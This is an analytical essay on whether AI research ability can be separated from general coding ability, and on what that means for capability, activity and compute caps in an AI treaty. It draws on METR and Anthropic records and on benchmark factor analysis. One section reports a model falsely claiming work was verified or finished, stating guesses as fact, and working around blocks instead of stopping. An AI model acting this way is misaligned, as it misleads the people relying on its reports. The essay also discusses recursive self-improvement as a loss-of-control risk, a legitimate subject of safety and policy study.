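# Whether AI research ability can be separated from general coding and reasoning ability, and what follows for a ban

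## The argument and its terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A single model can write software, work through a proof and draft a contract. Analysts often summarize this general ability as one score across many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. AI research ability is how well a model can improve AI systems by writing and running experiments, building the software that trains new models, and choosing what to try.

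Some proposals for governing AI would forbid only models with too much AI research ability. One objection is that this ability consists of the same coding and reasoning skills that make a model useful for everything else, so the ban would in practice apply to every frontier model. If the objection is right, a government that signs such a ban gives up far more than automated AI research. Otherwise, a treaty could stop the use of AI that most worries the ban's supporters and preserve much of the technology's commercial value.

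### Why some people want to limit automated AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides the work of improving models into two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code that runs an experiment, keep it from crashing, find bugs and assemble data. The scientist's job relies on research judgment, also called research taste, which is the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting their results correctly.

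The case for limits starts from a feedback loop now usually called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better successor, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Toner and colleagues describe two dangers that begin well before AI can do all the research itself. As AI systems take over more of the research, people understand and control less of it. And if research speeds up, companies, governments and the public have less time to notice a harmful new ability and respond. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, calls the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, because full automation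 would probably make progress extremely fast and could turn a small lead over rivals into a decisive one.

Many people in the field share the concern. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter's claims and judged the risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence.

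The speed of the loop is in dispute. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have used one generation of models to write code for the next for years. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that such benchmarks favour problems a computer can mark right or wrong, and that much of research does not consist of such problems.

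### Three kinds of cap

A capability cap forbids models that can do more than a stated amount, whatever their owners use them for. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each next piece of a text, so a lower figure means better prediction. It tracks general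 ability and has no term for research skill, so a cap set in perplexity would not separate the two.

An activity cap forbids or limits a use, such as automated AI research, but leaves the model itself legal. IFP interprets "pacing" as this kind of cap. Regulators would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, incentives would push computing power and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI. *Article VIII*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, similarly restricts research by listing kinds of work rather than kinds of model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more broadly for rules based on what a developer does rather than narrowly on the properties of its models.

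A compute cap limits the computing power that anyone may use to train or run models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favour. It would ban training runs above a set size, require all large clusters of AI chips to be in monitored data centres, and track new chips closely. Inspectors can enforce a cap by counting chips, without knowing what a model can do, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates cited by Barnett put the reduction at threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at threefold, a model that takes just over the limit to train today could be matched in two years with a ninth of the computing power. The MIRI plan therefore restricts research as well, which makes it both a compute cap and an activity cap.

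MacAskill's proposal combines the kinds differently, giving an international project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at dangerous abilities, chiefly the automation of AI research or chip design. Companies could still train very large models and make major profits, provided those models could not do AI research. The objection is stronger against this proposal than against any of the others above.

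### The argument in five premises

The steps below are a reconstruction of the objection. Various people assert parts of it, but no one named here asserts all of it.

1. AI research draws mostly on coding and reasoning.
2. Buyers and governments value frontier models for those same skills.
3. No known method removes AI research ability from a model and keeps its coding and reasoning.
4. So any capability cap low enough to exclude research-capable models also excludes frontier models.
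5. So supporters of such a cap would be asking states to ratify, and inspectors to enforce, a halt to frontier development.

The condition that premise 3 describes is entanglement: nobody can remove AI research ability or hold it down without large losses in general ability.

Aaron Scher of MIRI made a closely related argument in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on a draft treaty. Scher contrasted AI with nuclear technology, where a treaty can allow power stations and forbid warheads, and said that more powerful AI "directly correlates with being more dangerous". The remark was about danger in general rather than research skill, and Scher did not offer it as a reason against a ban. Scher argued for stopping both large training runs and AI research, because progress would continue if either one went on.

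A scientist at a frontier company supported Premise 1 more directly, telling Field and colleagues that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research) and might need only a little more work. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a similar path. But these were forecasts, and 15 of the 25 also distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, often expecting the ideas to be harder to automate.

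A test from the summer of 2026 found that gap in practice. According to Salvaggio, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were bad at using feedback and at abandoning an approach that had plainly failed. This counts against premise 1, at least for the agents of mid-2026, since their coding skill had evidently run ahead of their research judgment. It supports a ban less than it might seem to, because a gap that developers have not yet closed is not necessarily one that a regulator could keep open while coding ability improves. Several companies have made closing it an explicit goal.

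Premise 4 also needs the overlap to run in a particular direction: frontier models must all be research-capable. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a system able to take over a researcher's entire job could also take over most other jobs. That sounds like support, but it is the converse, since it puts the research-capable models among the broadly capable ones. It may even help the other side. Epoch AI expects AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it fully takes over research, and a cap placed between those two points would leave the ordinary work legal. I would not lean on this very far, though, because

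 much of the evidence comes from occupations such as medical science, where people handle samples and equipment. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so the gap there could be far narrower.

Premise 5 doesn't specify what would stop. Barnett's plan, like the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt further advances but let people keep using current systems, on the assumption that those are safe. A capability cap set below models already on sale would mean giving up more, because those models would be withdrawn too. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that a country giving up such systems alone would lose scientific, economic and strategic power. Premise 5 is an objection to anyone who offers a research-only ban as an alternative that gives up little,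 but not to MIRI's plan, since a halt is the purpose of its treaty.

### A strong version and a weak version

In the strong version of the argument, separation is impossible because anything that lowers AI research ability also lowers coding and reasoning ability. A single model would refute this if it had frontier scores on general work but still did poorly at AI research after skilled people had tried hard to get research out of it.

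The weak version grants that separation is possible but holds that it sacrifices substantial general ability or is easy to undo. No single demonstration can settle this, because it depends on how much general ability the model loses and how much money, data and time someone else would need to restore the research ability. MacAskill, who argues for separation, concedes that easy reversal is a risk. Third parties might fine-tune a permitted model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it had the prohibited abilities, and preventing this might be too difficult.

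The weak version may be nearly as serious a problem for a treaty as the strong one. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop harmful successors or could be modified to do so. Under that definition, a treaty would ban a model whose research skills return after cheap fine-tuning, just as it would ban one that never lost them. Much then depends on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can refuse to let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights it has released for anyone to download.

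### Four places where separation could be tried

Developers and regulators could try to separate AI research from general coding and reasoning by what a model knows, what it can do, which uses its provider allows, or how high they set the threshold.

A developer targeting knowledge would leave papers and code about training AI out of a model's training data, or try to erase their effects afterwards. This would succeed if the model did poorly on AI research problems, kept its scores elsewhere, and still did poorly on those problems when a user pasted the missing papers into the prompt. The last condition is the hardest to meet because, as Toner and colleagues note, current systems can use whatever a user supplies with the task. A strong general reasoner might therefore recover the missing knowledge by reading the papers. If it did, removing that knowledge from the model would achieve very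 little.

Skills are harder to remove than facts if premise 1 is right. If research scores rose and fell with general scores across many models, that would be limited evidence for entanglement, since developers train for both at once and this alone could explain the pattern. Models with equal general scores and very different research scores would be evidence against it. More direct evidence comes from training experiments that suppress the research skill, then measure how much other abilities decline and how much of the skill fine-tuning restores. Research judgment looks like the most promising target, because a model could lack it and still write excellent software. However, judging which experiment to run next is also valuable outside AI research, for example to drug companies.

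A provider can instead leave the model's skills intact and block their use for AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with limits on help for frontier model development that it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Evidence for this approach would be a filter that seldom stops ordinary programmers and that researchers cannot evade by splitting a project into innocent-looking coding jobs. Frequent false blocks or frequent evasion would count against it. Premise 4 does not apply here, because the model stays legal, but enforcement becomes the difficulty. Barnett observes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run it. Anyone with a copy of the weights could therefore do research without the filter.

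Finally, premise 4 depends on the height of the cap, which must be "low enough". In their interviews, Field and colleagues defined research-automating AI broadly, as systems that meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier models. If Thickstun is right about how companies have worked for years, a cap at that level would cover several generations of existing models. Amazon's threshold, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), is far higher. A model crosses it only when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that pose severe risk. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. A cap at Amazon's threshold would therefore have left Claude legal, so premise 4 is false for a cap that high at that time.

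It would become true if progress continued. IFP cites statements in which OpenAI and Anthropic leaders predict full automation by 2028, and a simple METR forecast in which AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A high cap would therefore delay the halt, but nobody can say confidently for how long.

Concern about safety margins, by contrast, is a reason to set the line lower, where it covers more of the frontier. Scher compares continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, and Barnett adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous development by itself. Researchers also told Field and colleagues that the more concretely someone defines a red line, by a benchmark score for instance, the less closely it matches the risk behind it. Separation by height would look workable if a test could reliably distinguish models that assist researchers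 from models that replace them, and if the frontier took years to move from one to the other. It would look less workable if that move took a few months, or if competent testers put the same model on opposite sides of the line.

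## What AI research work consists of

The easiest way to check premise 1, that AI research draws mostly on coding and reasoning, is to break a project into its parts. Suppose a team wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from its training data would let a small language model reach the same accuracy with less computing power. The table divides that project into six steps.

| Step | General skill | Knowledge specific to AI |
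|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis: near-duplicates waste training time | Reading widely, noticing gaps, drawing analogies | Earlier results on filtering data, both published and private |
| Experiment design: choose a model size, a comparison run and a number of repeats | Controlled comparison, statistics | Which results from small models tend to hold for large ones |
| Code: write the filter and adapt the training program | Programming | Software that splits one training run across many chips |
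| Running and debugging | Fault-finding, patience | Telling a failing training run from a noisy one |
| Analysis | Statistics, suspicion of one's own results | Known flaws in the benchmarks |
| Decision: drop the idea, repeat the test or scale it up | Weighing cost against likely benefit | A sense of what the next large training run needs |

Drug companies and banks would pay for everything in the middle column, so a regulator trying to isolate AI research ability would have to look in the right-hand column. Some of the knowledge there is in published papers, and the rest builds up inside companies as staff run large experiments and remember what went wrong.

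The steps roughly follow researchers' accounts in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Toner and colleagues assign the first two mainly to research scientists and the next two mainly to research engineers.

Epoch AI found that researchers form hypotheses quickly and spend far longer implementing them, although both are crucial. The interviewers also showed the eight participants sample tests for AI systems, which involved implementing machine-learning experiments and debugging. Six of them predicted that an AI able to solve such tests by itself would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours. Participants disagreed much more about when that would happen than about which tasks mattered. The sample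 is small, and the time a task takes is an imperfect guide to its importance, since one bad hypothesis can waste a month of good engineering.

IFP describes models of automation that divide all this work into two parts, software engineering and research taste. Toner and colleagues instead divide it into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a research programme. Higher levels require more experience and more information about what the organisation has already tried. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation.

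IFP's evidence is stronger for engineering than for research taste. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months. For research taste, IFP cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days improved it by 23%. The difference is large, but the comparison covers only one problem and two researchers.

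### Records from inside Anthropic

Everyday work is a better guide than tests to what a model contributes. Developers publish a document called a system card alongside a new model, and the most detailed public record of everyday work comes from the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published on June 9, 2026. The two models share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. For the card, Anthropic sampled 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5 by its own staff. Claude searched the transcripts for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, and Anthropic grouped the results.

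In the largest group that Anthropic illustrates, with 41 cases, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 cases it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping, in four it ignored an explicit instruction or required step, and in three it invented details it had never observed. Together these make 73 cases, about 8% of the sample, if no case falls into two groups.

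One engineer, for example, asked Claude to monitor a new change to a live system. Claude searched for only one type of error and reported that the release looked healthy, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Its first estimate of the damage was about 20 times too low. In another session, Claude told a user that a rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it.

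Anthropic presented these examples as a significant reason to think that Mythos 5 could not replace its research staff. It chose them mainly from engineering work, so they provide little evidence about the model's taste in experiments. But none of the failures is specific to AI research. An assistant that reports unfinished work as checked would be just as unwelcome at a law firm or a hospital, and a developer that fixes the habit for those customers also gets a better research engineer. This is evidence for premise 1, because a lack of ordinary care held the model back in these sessions.

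The card also describes sessions that an automated grader scored near the middle for value. In one, a researcher supplied the idea of steering a model's behaviour in a new direction by altering its internal activity. Claude read the existing code, answered conceptual questions, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. Anthropic (2026) concluded from its internal measures that AI's help was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". At the time, the overall effect was well short of a lasting doubling in the pace of progress.

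METR's tests before the release support the same conclusion. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. A month later, in July 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and still not close to replacing its scientists and engineers.

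The engineering part of AI research has changed quickly. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. The multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

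The company estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development in August 2026, which implies that people still led about three-quarters. This estimate is a more direct measure of judgment than the amount of code Claude writes, because leading work involves deciding what to do next, whereas an engineer can accept thousands of lines of code without giving up any decisions.

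Surveys provide limited evidence of how much AI raises productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed-up of three times from AI tools but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. They may have been thinking of METR's earlier experiment, in which open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, raises similar doubts about Anthropic's internal survey, including what exactly staff were asked and how long they spent answering.

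### How much faster research goes when only the engineering improves

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 spent on engineering and 30 on choosing hypotheses, interpreting results and deciding what to do next. A new model makes the engineering ten times faster and does nothing for the rest. The project now takes 7 + 30 = 37 days, so research is about 2.7 times as fast. If the model also doubles the speed of the remaining work, the project takes 7 + 15 = 22 days, and research is about 4.5 times as fast.

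This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a system gains when only some of its parts speed up. If *s* is the share of time spent on engineering, *g* the speed-up in engineering and *h* the speed-up in everything else, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*s*/*g* + (1 − *s*)/*h*)

The slow part of the work limits how much research can speed up. If *s* is 70% and there is no gain in judgment, research could become at most 3.3 times as fast, even if engineering took no time at all. Toner and colleagues describe this as one possible future for automated research, in which progress continues at a manageable pace because people remain the bottleneck.

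The more awkward result for a ban is that research can speed up a lot before reaching the ceiling, since a model that only codes well already accelerates it. Even if a regulator could hold research judgment at its present level while coding improved, research in the example would still go 2.7 times as fast. Holding back engineering ability would work much better, because doubling only the speed of the other work would make research about 1.2 times as fast, but engineering is what most customers are paying for.

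The result depends heavily on how researchers divide their time.

| Share of time spent on engineering | Engineering 10 times faster | Everything else also 2 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 4.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 7.1 times |

No public measurement shows which row describes a frontier company. If engineering were 30% of the work, most of the possible gain would come from judgment, and a rule aimed at judgment would make much more sense. Epoch AI's interviews suggest that engineering's share is higher. The tenfold speed-up is also an assumption. With the threefold figure from METR's survey, a project that is 70% engineering would go only 1.9 times as fast.

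Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of work, and they probably don't. When code becomes cheap, a team can run five versions of an experiment instead of arguing about which one to run. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, allows for this with a standard formula from economics:

*U* = [*β* · *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

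Here *U* is the increase in a researcher's output, *β* is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, *g* is the speed-up in coding, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. When *σ* is 0, extra code can't substitute for other work at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. With *β* at 70% and *g* at 10, it gives the same 2.7. *U* rises to 3.7 when *σ* is 0.5 and to 5.0 when *σ* is 1, where the formula becomes *g*^*β*.

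Kwa argues that *σ* is at least 0.5. If researchers once spent half their time coding and the mix of work were fixed, their code output could at most have doubled, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. In the simplest case, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, and the estimate stays close to that for any *σ* between 0.5 and 2.

The eightfold figure is the weak point, because AI may use more lines to do the same job and people now generate tools they would not have written by hand. In METR's earlier experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. With a correction from the middle of that range, and allowing for smaller speed-ups on important code, Kwa's estimate falls to around two. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone.

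### The limit set by computing power

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and coding faster doesn't give them more chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a rough model in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. If compute stays fixed, the 2.7-fold gain in the worked example shrinks to 2.7^0.55, or about 1.7, and the 4.5-fold gain shrinks to about 2.3. In this model, doubling the pace of research without more compute takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour.

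This weakens the claim that a good coding model can set off runaway progress by itself, but it leaves a substantial acceleration. It also helps explain why Kwa estimated that researchers' output had more than doubled, while Anthropic said in the spring of 2026 that the overall pace of its progress was well short of doubling.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR later tried to measure that overall pace directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

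The main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

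METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. The 80% share it credited to AI was a guess, and it said other factors had probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these judgments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

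The private figures seem to have been less reassuring than the public ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that someone who looked only at released models could still have seen a single jump with the Mythos generation followed by normal progress. The continued acceleration becomes visible when unreleased models are included.

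METR's finding about judgment matters most for premise 1. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, probably mainly because of AI, while people still did the most important work. A cap that applied only once a model could do that work alone would have missed all of this acceleration. It is unclear how far the acceleration extends to messier abilities.

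Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates the speed-up in human labour implied by METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute and methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving methods takes labour and experiment compute. If these count equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's tentative estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

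A tenfold gain is difficult to get from engineering alone. In the worked example, where engineering takes 70% of the time, speeding it up could give at most a 3.3-fold gain. If Cotra is right, AI must already be helping with the other 30%, engineering must take up more of the work than the example assumes, or extra code must be replacing some of the thinking.

A fourth possibility is that Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase their compute to match. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. If labour and experiment compute grew in step, then under Greenblatt's exponents 55% of the gain would come from labour and 45% from compute. AI's share of the gain would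 then fall from METR's 80% to about 44%. This estimate assumes that compute doesn't become much more expensive as a company uses more of it, which Tadepalli accepts is probably false. If the price rises steeply, AI's share would be larger.

Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules limiting the chips available for experiments, which would be a compute cap rather than a capability cap.

### Whether judgment is a separate target

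Supporters of a rule aimed at research ability can still use these records to argue for it. Anthropic's models became very good at engineering well before they became good at choosing experiments. METR found the same gap in its tests, as did the researchers who graded AI agents on unpublished NeurIPS projects. If coding and judgment were a single skill, they should have improved together. A regulator might therefore allow models to write any code but forbid models that can run a research programme.

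The gap was real in mid-2026 but has been closing. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on the benchmark TasteVal. The worked example also suggests that a rule that stopped AI judgment from improving would still leave much of the acceleration in place. Tadepalli quotes Anthropic staff who describe trying ten ideas at once to see what works, and one who says that ideas and compute are now the only bottlenecks. When testing an idea takes little work, a team can get by with worse judgment about which ideas to test.

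The missing judgment probably isn't specific to AI, either. The June system card describes a very similar weakness in biology. Expert reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced new approaches, tended to extend whatever framing a user gave it, and carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. A biotechnology company would want Anthropic to fix all of these problems. On one protein-design task, Mythos 5 was already better than earlier models at ignoring misleading data, which Anthropic took as a sign of improved scientific judgment. A developer that limited such judgment to prevent AI research would probably also make its model worse at biology.

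Private knowledge is a more promising target. Anthropic said that its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that its rivals, which have capable coding models of their own, still lack information that would help them. Toner and colleagues say that a realistic benchmark for the upper rungs of their ladder would need a company's training code, datasets and records of past experiments, most of which outsiders cannot see. Some of what experienced researchers know may not be written down.

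But a model can pick up the written part quickly. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of new data scientists who give their team's entire codebase to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and soon become productive with its help. An AI company could likewise give a model the experiment records it already owns. Keeping that material out of a model's training data would therefore achieve little at the companies whose research most worries the ban's supporters. A rule could instead forbid those companies from connecting their models to frontier training code and experiment records. That would be an activity cap, and the companies could still sell the same models to everyone else.

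## Whether research scores track general scores

The records in the previous section cover a few models, mostly from one company. Benchmark scores cover many more models, so they allow a broader check on premise 1. If AI research draws on the same skills as other work, models' scores on research tests should generally track their general scores.

### Finding a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" behind the pattern. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models. The usual calculation has five steps:

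1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. On a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 80 becomes +2.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. At 1, either score predicts the other perfectly along a rising straight line. At 0, a straight line is no help.
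4. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model, keeping the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, which serves as the common factor.
5. Divide the variance of that sum by the number of benchmarks. This gives the common factor's share of all the variance in the table.

If every pair among five benchmarks has the same correlation, *r*, the common factor accounts for (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the variance. That is 20% if *r* is 0, 60% if *r* is 0.5 and 90% if *r* is 0.875. A large common factor is therefore another way of describing high correlations and doesn't explain them.

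Strictly, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis also allows for error, using the equation *x* = *Lf* + *e*. Here *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* is a short list of hidden abilities, *L* records how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and *e* covers luck, wrongly marked answers and anything else specific to one test.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming problems (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Among those 19, the common factor accounted for 90% of the variance in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. The five tests had almost equal weights in that factor.

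That makes coding and knowledge look almost inseparable, but HumanEval had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test outside the five. Adding MMLU-Pro to the set reduced the number of models with complete results to nine and the common factor's share to 62%. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion. MMLU-Pro is also fairly new, so most models with both scores are recent and probably have similarly high HumanEval scores. That narrow range would lower the correlation even if the underlying skills were related.

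Release dates have the opposite effect. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together, much as height and vocabulary do among children of different ages. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The common factor still accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations stayed positive. This result is better evidence for premise 1 than the original 90%, because it compares models with others released around the same time.

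Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the common factor from the scores. The remaining HumanEval and GPQA Diamond scores had a correlation of −0.68, and Krakauer interprets such results as trade-offs between skills. However, the negative correlations result partly from the subtraction itself. It makes five equally weighted scores add up to about zero for every model, which forces their correlations to average about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They were between competition mathematics and science, and between school arithmetic and programming.

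None of these benchmarks tests AI research. They show that coding, reasoning and knowledge mostly rise together, which is evidence about research ability only if research consists of those skills.

### Model size as the hidden cause

A common factor might simply measure model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this using the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. When Kearns predicted each score from the model's number of weights, the average correlation between the prediction errors was 0.48. Kearns also built a statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities. The single dominant factor disappeared, and the new statistical model fit the scores better even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

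Size can't be the whole explanation, since 0.48 is still a substantial correlation. Kearns cites an earlier study of 591 models, by Ilić and Gignac, in which size explained only 25% of the variation in the common factor. But the number of weights doesn't reflect how much data a developer used, so some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in the amount of training data.

Coding and research scores may rise together mainly because bigger training runs improve both. If so, a developer might still be able to improve one without the other. This explanation would also favour a compute cap, which limits the shared cause, over a capability cap, which requires distinguishing research ability from coding ability.

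Kearns also describes a standard for calling an ability separate. For mathematics to qualify, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a history quiz. By the same standard, a regulator who wants to cap AI research ability needs several research tests whose scores correlate more closely with one another than with general scores.

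### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same tests, and old tests become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

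*C* is the model's capability, its index score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model should score 50% when *C* equals *D*. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the known results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but *α* is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an index score of 150 should therefore get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

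The formula builds in a common factor by giving each model only one *C*, so it can't be used to test whether research ability is separate. A model that was excellent at law and very poor at machine learning would get a middling score.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate versions of its general capabilities index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better at mathematics than its other results suggest. There is no version for AI research, which would test premise 1 directly. Building one would require at least two suitable benchmarks, and ideally far more. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to add 34 because the general index contained almost none.

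### Anthropic's use of a general index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect the kind of rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause. Anthropic does this with its own version of the index, which it calculates from internal results, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. In June 2026 Mythos 5 scored 161.3, and the best version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 158.9.

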